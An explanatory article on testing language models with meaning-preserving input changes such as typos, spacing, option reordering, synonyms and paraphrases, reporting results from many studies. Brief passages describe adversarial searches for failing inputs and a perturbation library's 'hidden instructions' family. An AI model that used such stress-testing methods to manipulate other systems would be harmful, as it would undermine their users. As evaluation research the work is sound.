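# Testing language models with changes to the input that preserve its meaning

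## What a meaning-preserving change is and what it tests

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models. People's messages to these assistants contain typos, stray spaces and oddly ordered sentences, whereas the tests that developers use to compare models consist mostly of carefully edited questions. Testing with meaning-preserving changes addresses this mismatch. The tester runs a model on questions with known answers, alters the text of each question in a way that keeps the right answer the same, and runs the model again. If the score falls, the model's success depended partly on how the questions were written.

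A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from the humanities to the sciences. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, made to see whether the output changes, and the original is called the clean input. Severity is how much of the input the tester perturbs, for example the share of words with a typo. Models process text in tokens, which are often whole common words or fragments of rare ones, so a misspelling can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones.

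A loss of accuracy can be reported in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. A fall from 80 to 72 percent is a drop of 8 percentage points, but a relative drop of 10 percent. The two measures can rank models differently. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a keyboard typo into one word in ten across four benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 86.9 to 73.2 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 58.8 to 47.6 percent for Mistral-7B. Qwen lost more points (13.7 against 11.2), but Mistral lost a larger share of its original accuracy (19 percent against 16). Papers do not always make the unit clear. When Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) write in *Brittlebench* that typos lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU by "roughly 2%", they appear to mean percentage points.

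### One question in five versions

The clean question below comes from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. The four altered versions are for illustration, and ␣ stands for a space.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Which of these objects is opaque? |
| Typo | Which of these objcets is opaque? |
| Altered spacing | Which of␣␣these objects is␣␣opaque? |
| Synonym | Which of these items is opaque? |
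| Paraphrase | Which of these objects lets no light through? |

The typo and the extra spaces are surface changes, which alter spelling, spacing, case, punctuation or layout but leave the words recognisable. The synonym and the paraphrase are rewordings, which swap words or restructure the sentence.

A reader would give the same answer to all five. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a software library for making such changes, reports a model that did not. When the spaces at some word boundaries in this question were doubled, the model's top choice changed from a brick wall, which is correct, to stained glass windows. The answer options did not change.

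A flip is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the input is perturbed. Replacing a word with one that people often confuse with it, such as "of" with "off", lowered the accuracy of Tran's models by less than one percentage point on average over 1,172 questions. Around fifty answers still changed on each model, but the new errors and lucky corrections nearly cancelled out.

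### What the test assumes

The test assumes that if the correct answer is unchanged, a changed output is a failure of the model. The person who typed "objcets" still wants to know which object is opaque. The model may receive the two spellings as quite different tokens, but as Romanou and colleagues argue, that is a design decision that doesn't matter to the user, who expects the same output.

The assumption fails if the edit changed the question without the tester noticing, since the model may then lose a mark for a sensible answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) includes one perturbation that changes meaning on purpose. It turned "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" into a question about the planet *not* known by that name. This tests whether a system follows the change, and where the old label no longer fit,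 Moradi and Samwald corrected it or removed the item. A model may also give different answers to identical input, so testers need to know how often its answers change when they rerun the same question, known as the noise floor, before they attribute a changed answer to an edit.

A stable answer also does not show that a model understood anything. A program that always picks option B never changes its answer. Models that are close to guessing produce differences that are mostly noise, so *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 models at working out what a user wants, discusses robustness only for the 28 models with clean accuracy above 30 percent on the benchmark in question.

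### Two criteria for preserved meaning

Romanou and colleagues define preserved meaning relative to the task. A perturbation preserves meaning if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. Deleting a necessary price from a word problem about shopping, for example, does not preserve meaning, because the problem can no longer be solved even though the answer key is unchanged. Changes of style or formality are acceptable as long as the answer stays the same. "Meaning-preserving" has this sense here unless otherwise qualified.

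The same edit can therefore count as meaning-preserving on one benchmark but not on another. Moradi and Samwald changed "Why in tennis are zero points called love?" to "Why in tennis were zero points called love?" Their task was to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, which doesn't depend on the tense. In a quiz on current affairs, changing "Who is the prime minister?" to "Who was the prime minister?" would make the item invalid.

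Linguists have a stricter criterion. The two texts must have the same truth conditions, which means they are true in exactly the same situations. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, aimed for this standard when they rewrote benchmark items with synonyms and altered syntax. Li, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, state it formally. Texts v and v′ mean the same if and only if ⟦v⟧ = ⟦v′⟧, where ⟦v⟧ is the set of possible worlds in which v is true.

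Nobody can inspect every possible world, so Li and colleagues replace the definition with a check for entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "An animal is asleep on the sofa", but not the reverse, so the pair fails. A separate model estimates the probability of entailment each way, and the score is the product

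S(v, v′) = P(v entails v′) × P(v′ entails v).

An edit counts as meaning-preserving if S reaches a threshold that the researchers set. S is the product of the scores in the two directions, so a low score in either direction makes S low. For example, scores of 0.95 and 0.30 give an S of about 0.29.

The tennis question fails the stricter criterion because a claim about the past and a claim about the present can differ in truth. An edit that preserves truth conditions usually passes the task-centred test too, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives an exception. If the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" can keep the meaning and still change the correct answer.

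The task-centred criterion is more useful for scoring a benchmark, because the score depends only on whether the answer is right. It also suits typos, which are awkward to judge by truth conditions because neither a bare question nor a non-word such as "objcets" is true or false. The linguistic criterion is useful when a researcher wants to know whether a model treats equivalent statements as equivalent, whatever the task. Under either criterion, researchers need to check whether a batch of edits qualifies, using human readers or a judge model (a language model that decides whether two texts mean the same).

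### Where the changes come from

Most perturbations are generated at random. For example, a program might pick random words and replace one letter in each with its neighbour on the keyboard. This takes little effort, works on any benchmark and lets the tester set the severity. Synonym swaps and paraphrases by another language model also belong in this group, as long as nobody selects them for how much they hurt the tested model's performance.

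Testers can instead collect errors that people have made. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gathered French errors from Wikipedia edits, German errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners, and Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers. They listed the misspellings of each word, then replaced every listed word in the test sentences with one of its misspellings. In a small sample of the German errors, 34 percent were phonetic (writing "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32 percent were missing letters, and the paper's artificial typos imitated neither kind.

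A search looks for a version of the input on which the model fails. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, ran one on six small models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. At each randomly chosen position, they used the model's internals to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens likely to hurt prediction most, tried them, and kept the one that hurt it most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. The searched replacements disrupted all six models more than the random ones. Because the replacements could be any token in the vocabulary, the comparison shows the effect of searching, not of meaning-preserving edits. Li and colleagues, by contrast, search only among substitutions that pass their entailment check, such as "discuss" or "chat" for "talk".

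Results from these sources are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in a benchmark correctly, but for each question exactly one of ten possible typos makes it fail. A tester who picks one typo at random per question will measure an accuracy of about 90 percent, while a tester who tries all ten and keeps the one that fails will measure zero. Accuracy with real users could fall anywhere in between, depending on which of the ten typos they tend to make. Random generation estimates an average over edits the tester designed, and collected errors estimate an average over errors some group of people made. A search shows that a failing version exists, but not how often anyone would type it. Moradi and Samwald set worst-case edits aside as rare in practice. A search also finds more failures when it makes more attempts.

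A model's average score on artificial typos can differ from its average score on real human errors. Belinkov and Bisk scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A French-to-English system trained on text with keyboard typos scored 38.9 on new keyboard typos but 16.9 on real human errors. The same system trained on clean text scored 17.4 on the human errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared typos designed to resemble human ones with naive random typos and found that models react differently to each.

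Differences in severity also make results harder to compare. Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard typos alter every word, while their real errors alter about half at most, so the higher scores on real errors do not show that such errors are milder. Severity may also differ between two studies of random typos. Zhu and colleagues altered one letter in between 5 and 30 percent of words, whereas the default setting in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50 percent chance of a typo. Tran's shared library aims to remove such mismatches by giving each edit one fixed definition. Some published figures also mix an average with a search. For example, the main results table in *Brittlebench* gives the drop from the most damaging perturbation in each group, which amounts to a small search over a short list.

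### From broken translators to current models

Research on the subject began to grow quickly with work on machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk tested three neural systems on transcripts of TED talks. Swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters cut the German-to-English score of Nematus, a leading system at the time, from 34.2 to 3.4. A German speaker who had never seen the well-known scrambled-letter text from the internet translated it easily, while the systems produced nonsense. Correcting real German errors with Google's spell-checker before translation raised Google Translate's score from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below its 38.7 on clean text.

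Moradi and Samwald applied the method to four language models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo), using fourteen kinds of edit and five tasks. Two misspelled words could change an answer. RoBERTa classified "What is the lenght of the caostline of the state of Alaska?" as a question about a place instead of a distance. With at most one edit to the letters of each input, average losses across models and tasks ranged from 7.8 to 18.4 points. ELMo, which builds its words from characters, lost least on every task. Twenty volunteers judged that 94 percent of the mild edits kept the meaning, but that only 39 percent of the riskier ones, such as deleting a word, left text that was still meaningful and consistent with the original label.

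These results come from old systems, and larger models have since become much better at reading damaged text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) shuffled all the letters in every word of short news passages and asked GPT-4 to restore them. GPT-4 reduced the edit distance, the number of single-letter corrections needed to turn the text back into the original, by 95 percent. When it answered questions directly from the scrambled passages, it kept 87.8 percent of the advantage that an intact passage gave it over one with random letters.

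Models that read better still do worse when their input contains typos. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French input, found losses of 0.63 to 1.79 points at its higher severity. The losses were smaller in the larger models of each family but never zero. When Zhu and colleagues mistyped one word in ten, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent, a much larger loss, though on different tasks and with different typos. A high score on clean input does not guarantee a small loss either. Among the models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy on the benchmark used for the noise test, but its loss from typos was nearly nine times that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

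## Changing spelling, spacing and layout

Programs make most surface changes. The *perturber* library, which Tran wrote at IBM Research, defines 68 perturbations in eleven families, and the order of its catalogue is convenient for describing the edits.

### One edit per call

The library works through a single function, which takes a text, the name of a perturbation, its settings and a seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices) and returns the altered text. The library resets its random number generator before every call, so the same inputs always produce the same output when the perturbation needs no language model. Tran ran each of these 63 perturbations 20 times, and every repeat matched. Two laboratories can therefore apply the same edit by sharing the inputs and using the same version of the library. Perturbations that call a language model, mostly paraphrases, may not produce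 the same output each time.

To combine edits, the tester feeds the output of one call into the next, and the order can change the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld". A study that combines edits has to report their order so that others can reproduce its inputs.

Six of the eleven families contain surface changes: word-level edits, character edits, formatting, normalisation (swapping equivalent conventions, such as straight and curly quotation marks), padding, and schema edits. Schema edits rearrange the machine-readable description of the answer format that some programs send with a question. The word-level family also includes a few rewordings, such as synonyms. The other five families are a control that returns the text unchanged, added framing such as a plea for urgency, paraphrases,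 changes to the order of reasoning, and hidden instructions. Tran flags hidden instructions as unsuitable for robustness tests because they change the task.

| Edit | What the program does | What it imitates | Severity setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key typo | Replaces a letter with one from an adjacent key | A finger landing on the wrong key | Share of words, plus the keyboard layout |
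| Inserted letter | Adds a letter or repeats one | A key pressed twice or held down | Share of words, number of extra letters |
| Deleted letter | Removes a letter | A key pressed too lightly | Share of words |
| Swapped letters | Exchanges two neighbouring letters | Fast typing with both hands | Share of words |
| Split or merged words | Adds a space inside a word or removes one between words | A stray or missed press of the space bar | Number of words or gaps |
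| Case | Capitalises everything, each word or random letters | Caps lock, a pasted heading | None for whole-text changes, share of letters for random ones |
| Punctuation | Drops end marks and initial capitals, or apostrophes | Casual chat messages | Usually all or nothing |
| Whitespace | Doubles spaces, inserts tabs or breaks lines at a fixed width | Text pasted from an email or a terminal | Share of gaps, or line width |
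| Look-alike characters | Replaces letters with similar ones from other alphabets | Text copied from a web page, or deliberate spoofing | Share of letters |
| Padding | Adds quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the whole prompt | A question pasted with its quotation marks | Number of added characters |
| Option order | Moves the answer options to different positions | The arbitrary order a question-writer chose | Which orders, and how many |

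The catalogue has no family for the last row, so a tester who wants to reorder answer options needs separate code.

### Typos, step by step

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the study of French input, gives an unusually complete recipe for neighbouring-key typos:

1. Multiply the number of words in the question by the target share, which is 5 percent at low severity and 10 percent at high severity. If the result is not a whole number, round it up or down at random.
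2. Set aside everything that must stay intact, including numbers, mathematical notation, headings and, in a task about the meaning of a particular word, that word.
3. From the rest, pick words of at least four letters, and in each pick a letter other than the first.
4. Replace that letter with one from an adjacent key (horizontally, vertically or diagonally) on the French AZERTY keyboard.
5. Discard the replacement if it produces another common French word.
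6. For the high-severity version, keep every low-severity typo and add more.

The fifth step protects the meaning. A slip from "o" to "i" on an English keyboard turns "form" into "firm", and the reader can't tell that there was a typo. The sixth step makes the two severities comparable. If the program drew new typos for the second version, a larger loss might come from changing words that matter more rather than from changing a greater number of words.

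Setting the number of typos as a percentage of words works badly for short inputs. The question "Which of these objects is opaque?" has six words, so 10 percent is 0.6 of a word, and random rounding would leave about four in ten such questions unaltered. The French study left out questions that had too few editable words for two levels of severity. A fixed number of typos is clearer for short questions.

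Other letter-level edits differ only in the fourth step, where the program inserts, deletes or swaps letters. Tran's library also has a "realistic" mode that mixes keyboard slips with common misspellings, doubled and dropped keys, phonetic errors and missed spaces. On ARC-Challenge, this mixture lowered models' scores by 2.30 percentage points on average. Stretched letters ("How areeee sedimentary rocksss made?") lowered them by 1.88 points, and doubled spaces by only 0.34.

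Some edits only make sense in certain languages. French speakers often leave out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") and accents ("ecole" for "école"), and the French study removes both. Its targets for removing apostrophes are 2.5 and 5 percent of words, half the usual rate, because fewer words contain them. It also excludes edits that would create a different word, such as changing "d'eux" (of them) to "deux" (two) or "où" (where) to "ou" (or). A tester in another language needs a similar list of edits to exclude.

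### What typos cost

The French study applied one of the three edits to each of 4,200 questions from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and rating product reviews. Six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, chose among fixed options without writing out their reasoning. The high-severity losses of 0.63 to 1.79 points are averages over all three edits and understate the effect of typos. Keyboard typos alone lowered scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points, more than missing apostrophes or accents did in any of the six models.

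Most of these losses are too small to be certain of. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the overall losses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were statistically significant. Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy with typos in 10 percent of words than with typos in 5 percent. Most answers that changed from correct to wrong were on questions where the model had given nearly equal probability to its two most probable options.

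Losses were larger and varied more in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, which tested 41 models on 500 commands to a voice assistant. The models had to match each command to one of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean input, the loss from typos ranged from 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 25.9 for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Typos cut Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 71.8 percent to 60.1, slightly below Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 62.4 percent to 61.1. The commands average fewer than seven words, so one typo damages about 15 percent of the words in a typical command. The study used only one random set of typos and gives no typo rate, so its exact figures are hard to compare with those of other studies.

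The same study found that removing punctuation made almost no difference and that swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. The loss from lowercasing was exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models, which suggests that the commands were already in lower case and the models received the same text twice. If so, the result doesn't show that the models can handle lowercasing. Testers can catch this problem by counting how many inputs an edit changes before they run any model.

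*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) varied severity much more widely. It introduced typos, doubled letters or missing letters in 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words in each question and tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Averaging the MMLU scores of all twelve gives the following accuracy drops, in percentage points.

| Edit | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
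| Typo | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Doubling a letter lowers scores less than half as much as a typo does, perhaps because all the original letters remain. Individual models also differ widely from the averages. With typos in half the words, Gemma-7B lost 3.4 points and Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic and filtered text, had seen few typos in training, but they did not test this. When they generated the edited questions three times with different seeds, MMLU scores typically varied by half a point to one point.

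The effect of a given severity also depends on the task. Typos in one word in ten lowered scores by 1.6 points here, but by 9 to 14 points for the models that Zhu and colleagues tested on reasoning. Some scores in *LANTERN* rose. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, Mistral-7B-Instruct went from 47.2 to 48.4 percent with typos in 10 percent of words, while Phi-4 fell from 50.1 to 44.8. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and their scores rose and fell without a pattern.

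Gemma-2-2B scored 7.35 percent on the clean version of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 22.17 percent after typos. Its instruction-tuned version rose from 9.38 to 28.90 percent. Kodavali and Singh count Gemma-2-2B as robust on this benchmark, but these gains are implausibly large. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10 percent, and clean scores below that point to a fault in the clean run. Any accuracy change measured from a faulty clean score is unreliable.

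### Padding, separators and answer formats

Layout edits leave every word intact. The simplest is padding, which adds a chosen number of quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the prompt. Tran calls padding the most disruptive family in the catalogue but publishes no figures for it. Brittlebench also includes padding among its edits, which lowered benchmark scores by up to about 21 percent.

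Benchmark prompts often begin with a few solved examples, with a separator between them. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, such as a comma, a line break or a hash sign, and changed nothing else. MMLU scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the separator. A larger Llama model was no less sensitive.

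Like the results of a search, these gaps show extremes rather than typical effects. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with its best separator ("@") and 33.0 percent with its worst ("?"), but it averaged 69.3 percent over all 30. A few separators caused most of the drop. Telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect raised scores, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

Su and colleagues cite an even wider range from a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, in which prompt formatting changed scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. By contrast, *PromptPrism* (2025) found no statistically significant differences when the delimiters changed, although performance moved by between −9 and +1 percent relative to the baseline. Because the test could not distinguish a 9 percent loss from chance, it could also have missed a real effect of moderate size.

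A large range can also come from the scoring program. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked four models the same questions from seven benchmarks with five sets of instructions on how to format the answer, such as giving only the answer or using JSON, a data format. The range between the best and worst instructions averaged 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. Under the JSON instruction, Phi-4 began 85.3 percent of its replies with the marker that opens a block of code, even though the prompt forbade such markup. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8 percent of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7 percent.

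Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, which left little room for anything besides the answer. Phi-4's range therefore reflects how well it follows a format more than what it knows. Failing to follow a format matters to a developer whose software has to read the reply, but it is a different problem from failing to understand a question. Testers who vary the format should report the share of readable replies alongside accuracy.

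### Order and labels of answer options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change which one is correct, but a model may favour a particular letter or a particular place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two tendencies. "A" may be a more probable token than "D" because it is more common in English, or the model may favour the last option because it came most recently. Moving the correct answer from B to D changes both its letter and its place, so this test cannot separate the two tendencies. Relabelling the options without moving them, for example as D, C, B, A, could do so.

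In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU with the correct answer in the same position for every question, then repeated the run for each of the other positions and measured the gap between the best and worst positions. When the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to answer directly, the gap was 15.3 points. Adding five solved examples to the prompt widened it to 56.9. Asking the model to think step by step, without examples, reduced it to 5.1.

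Larger models generally did better, with exceptions. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points when it answered directly, but Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1, almost twice that of Qwen3-8B. Results in English did not carry over to other languages. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-5.2 again had a gap of 3.6 points in English, but 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less bias in its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering.

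Studies that shuffle the options at random usually find little change in accuracy. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models on medical questions by less than one point. This is consistent with the larger gaps. If a model leans towards A and the benchmark is balanced, the correct answer is at A for about a quarter of the questions both before and after shuffling. The bias helps on different questions each time, but the model's average accuracy stays about the same.

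Individual answers can still be unstable. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through all positions and counted the questions on which a model did not choose the same option every time. This count is broader than a count of flips because it includes moves from one wrong answer to another. The share was 20 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, 23 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 55 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On the easier ARC-Challenge, it ranged from 6 to 30 percent. Asking Llama to reason first made its accuracy almost the same at every position, but its choice still changed on 53 percent of MMLU questions.

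Stronger models seem to be less affected by changes in layout. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed frontier models' answers on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of questions and small models' answers on 25 to 30 percent.

Reordering the answer options can make a question invalid. Hanna and Feng found 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", which no longer make sense at the top of the list. A tester should leave these questions out or keep that option last. Kodavali and Singh replaced the correct option with "None of these", which cut Phi-4's MMLU accuracy from 76.9 to 33.8 percent. The new option is technically correct, but the edit removes the text of the answer, so it tests whether a model can reject every other option. The result should not be averaged with those for typos and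 spacing.

### Choosing edits and severities

The right edits depend on where the input comes from. For an assistant that people type to, reasonable edits are typos of several kinds, missing end punctuation, capitals and apostrophes, and doubled spaces. Typos in 5 and 10 percent of words are a sensible start until the tester can measure how often actual users make errors. In questions shorter than about twenty words, 5 percent is less than one word, so testing with one typo and then two works better. Rates of 30 or 50 percent help rank models whose scores drop by similar amounts at 10 percent, but results at those rates are a poor estimate of what ordinary users will experience.

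Testing with keyboard typos is of little use for a system that receives transcribed speech, where missing punctuation and capitals are more plausible. For text that users paste from documents, the natural changes to test are hard line breaks, merged words, tabs and curly quotation marks, and most of these need only an on/off setting, not levels of severity. If software reads the model's reply, the tests need several answer formats and, if the software sends a schema, a reordered version of it. Tests in other languages need to account for the local keyboard layout and accents, and to check the order of answer options separately.

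On a multiple-choice benchmark, testing the correct answer in every position is better than shuffling the options once, because a single shuffle can hide a strong bias. Testing every position multiplies the number of runs by the number of options. If the number of runs is limited, this test is most useful for small models and models that answer without reasoning, because option order affects them most.

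Testers should run each edit separately before combining any, and use at least three seeds for random edits. If they can test only one surface change, typos are the best choice, because they hurt performance the most in both the French study and the comparison of 41 models.

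## Rewording a question and checking that the meaning survived

A program can usually make surface changes to a question without altering its meaning. Rewording is riskier because any new word or sentence structure can change the meaning, so testers have to check the reworded questions as well as the model's answers.

### Ways to reword

The simplest method replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary. Tran's library takes them from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and uses the surrounding sentence to choose the sense. This helps stop "bank" from becoming "riverside" in a question about loans. It doesn't protect fixed expressions such as "prime number", which could become "chief number" because "prime" and "chief" are synonyms in many sentences.

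*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) had a language model grade students' answers, then altered the answers with a software library for editing text. Synonyms made the grades less reliable than typos or simulated scanning errors did. In some cases the synonym had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar, and the model marked the answer wrong, as a careful teacher might have.

A language model can choose synonyms that fit the context. Kostić and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to replace words with suitable synonyms but keep the meaning and the technical terms. The model returned the new text with a list of every replacement. Checking is much faster with this list because a reader can scan pairs of words instead of rereading every question.

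To change the syntax, Kostić and colleagues combined rules with a language model. A parser, which labels the grammatical role of each word, found the subject, objects and clauses of the main sentence. Rules then determined which changes were possible. The passive, for example, needs a subject and a direct object, and the rules excluded sentences whose main verb is "have", since "A garden is had by the house" is not normal English. The program picked one of the possible changes at random, and Llama made it, leaving subordinate clauses unchanged. The eight changes are the four below and their reverses (the example sentences are for illustration).

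| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | Maslow proposed the idea. | The idea was proposed by Maslow. |
| Moved clause | That the bridge would fail was obvious. | It was obvious that the bridge would fail. |
| Moved question word | Plants absorb which gas? | Which gas do plants absorb? |
| Reordered objects | The nurse gave the patient a leaflet. | The nurse gave a leaflet to the patient. |

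For a free paraphrase, the tester asks a language model to rewrite the whole question and keep its meaning. Tran's library can also request a more formal or simpler style, or translate the question into another language and back, which changes the text more if the two languages are distant.

Paraphrasing models differ widely in how much they change the wording and how often they keep the meaning. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, gave several models the same paraphrasing instruction and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether the meaning survived. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B kept the meaning in 98.7 percent of cases but stayed close to the original wording. Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording far more but kept the meaning in only 64.7 percent. DeepSeek-V3 did well at both varying the wording and keeping the meaning (96.4 percent), but it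 was judging its own paraphrases.

Free paraphrases can also make a question easier, as Tran warns. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases by GPT-4o did not lower most models' scores much, possibly because the rewrites put awkward questions into more standard language.

### Keeping the worst of several paraphrases

A tester can write several paraphrases of each question and count the question as failed if the model gets any of them wrong. Yu and colleagues trained small models to write paraphrases that cause errors. During training, DeepSeek-V3 first checked whether each paraphrase kept the question's meaning, and those that changed it earned no reward. The rest earned reward for keeping the meaning and for differing from other paraphrases of the same question. In the second stage, a paraphrase earned reward only if it also made a question-answering model, Qwen2.5-3B, give a wrong or inexact answer.

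Yu and colleagues then tested eight models, each on the questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. On SimpleQuestions, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9 percent of these questions when given a single paraphrase of each. When given five paraphrases of each, it failed on at least one of them for 26.0 percent of the questions. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 36.8 and 73.7 percent.

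These figures leave out every question that went from wrong to right, so they are not accuracy drops. A model that guessed correctly on the original wording will often miss on a new one, and the reverse happens too. When Qwen3-8B answered up to eight paraphrases of each SimpleQuestions item, it got 21.2 percent of the paraphrases right. It answered every version correctly for 6.1 percent of the questions and at least one version correctly for 38.3 percent. The paraphrases given to GPT-5 were also harder than ordinary speech, because the instruction to the paraphraser suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few users would type. As with any search for failures, GPT-5's failure rate on five such paraphrases does not predict how often it would fail for ordinary users.

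### Synonyms against syntax in 23 models

Kostić and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of synonyms with syntax changes. They tested 23 models with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters on three benchmarks, each in its original form, with synonyms and with altered syntax. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the settings made the output as repeatable as possible.

Besides MMLU, they used SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The score used here, F1, measures how much the words of its answer overlap with those of the correct one. AMEGA has doctors' descriptions of 20 patients, with open questions about diagnosis and treatment. Another language model scores the answers against clinical guidelines, giving up to 50 points per patient.

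| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 of 50 |
| Average loss from syntax changes | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 of 50 |
| Agreement of model rankings before and after synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Agreement of model rankings before and after syntax changes | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Correlation between model size and loss from synonyms | 0.84 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

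Synonym substitutions reduced accuracy more than syntax changes did on all three benchmarks. On MMLU, the loss from synonyms was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. The exception, Gemma-3-270M, scored only 13.3 percent on the original questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

The rows on rankings give Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. MMLU had the largest losses but the most stable ranking, because synonyms lowered the scores of all 18 models with a clean accuracy above 60 percent by similar amounts, between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Rankings changed more on SQuAD, where many models have close scores. GPT-4.1-Nano dropped from 8th place to 12th with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with syntax changes.

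Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on the particular words of a question than on an abstract grasp of grammar. They also conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust, since larger models tended to lose more on MMLU and less on the other two benchmarks.

### A technical term that did not survive

Both conclusions assume that the synonyms kept the meaning, but the paper's own example casts doubt on this. The MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". The three wrong options also lost their names: "Homeostatic regulation" became "Equilibrium regulation", "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing" and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit".

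All four are technical terms from psychology, which Llama had been instructed to keep. They are names, so they have no synonyms in the ordinary sense. Textbooks call Maslow's theory the "hierarchy of needs", and "ladder of necessities" does not refer to an established theory, so the reworded item fails the linguistic criterion. It might still pass the task-centred criterion, because a student who knows the theory could find the answer by elimination. But if the question tests whether the student knows the term, the swap would remove what is being tested.

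Kostić and colleagues do not report having people or a judge model check how many items this happened to, so some of the 7.72 points may come from questions whose meaning changed. The comparison with syntax has a related weakness, because in the same illustration the syntax change put the question in the passive but left all four options alone. The two versions therefore differ in whether the options changed as well as in the kind of rewording.

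On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues told the model to leave the answer unchanged wherever it appeared in the passage. Synonyms then lowered the score by 3.38 points and syntax changes by 2.72, a much narrower gap than on MMLU. This fits the suspicion that rewritten options caused much of the MMLU loss, but doesn't prove it, because finding an answer in a passage is a different task from recalling one.

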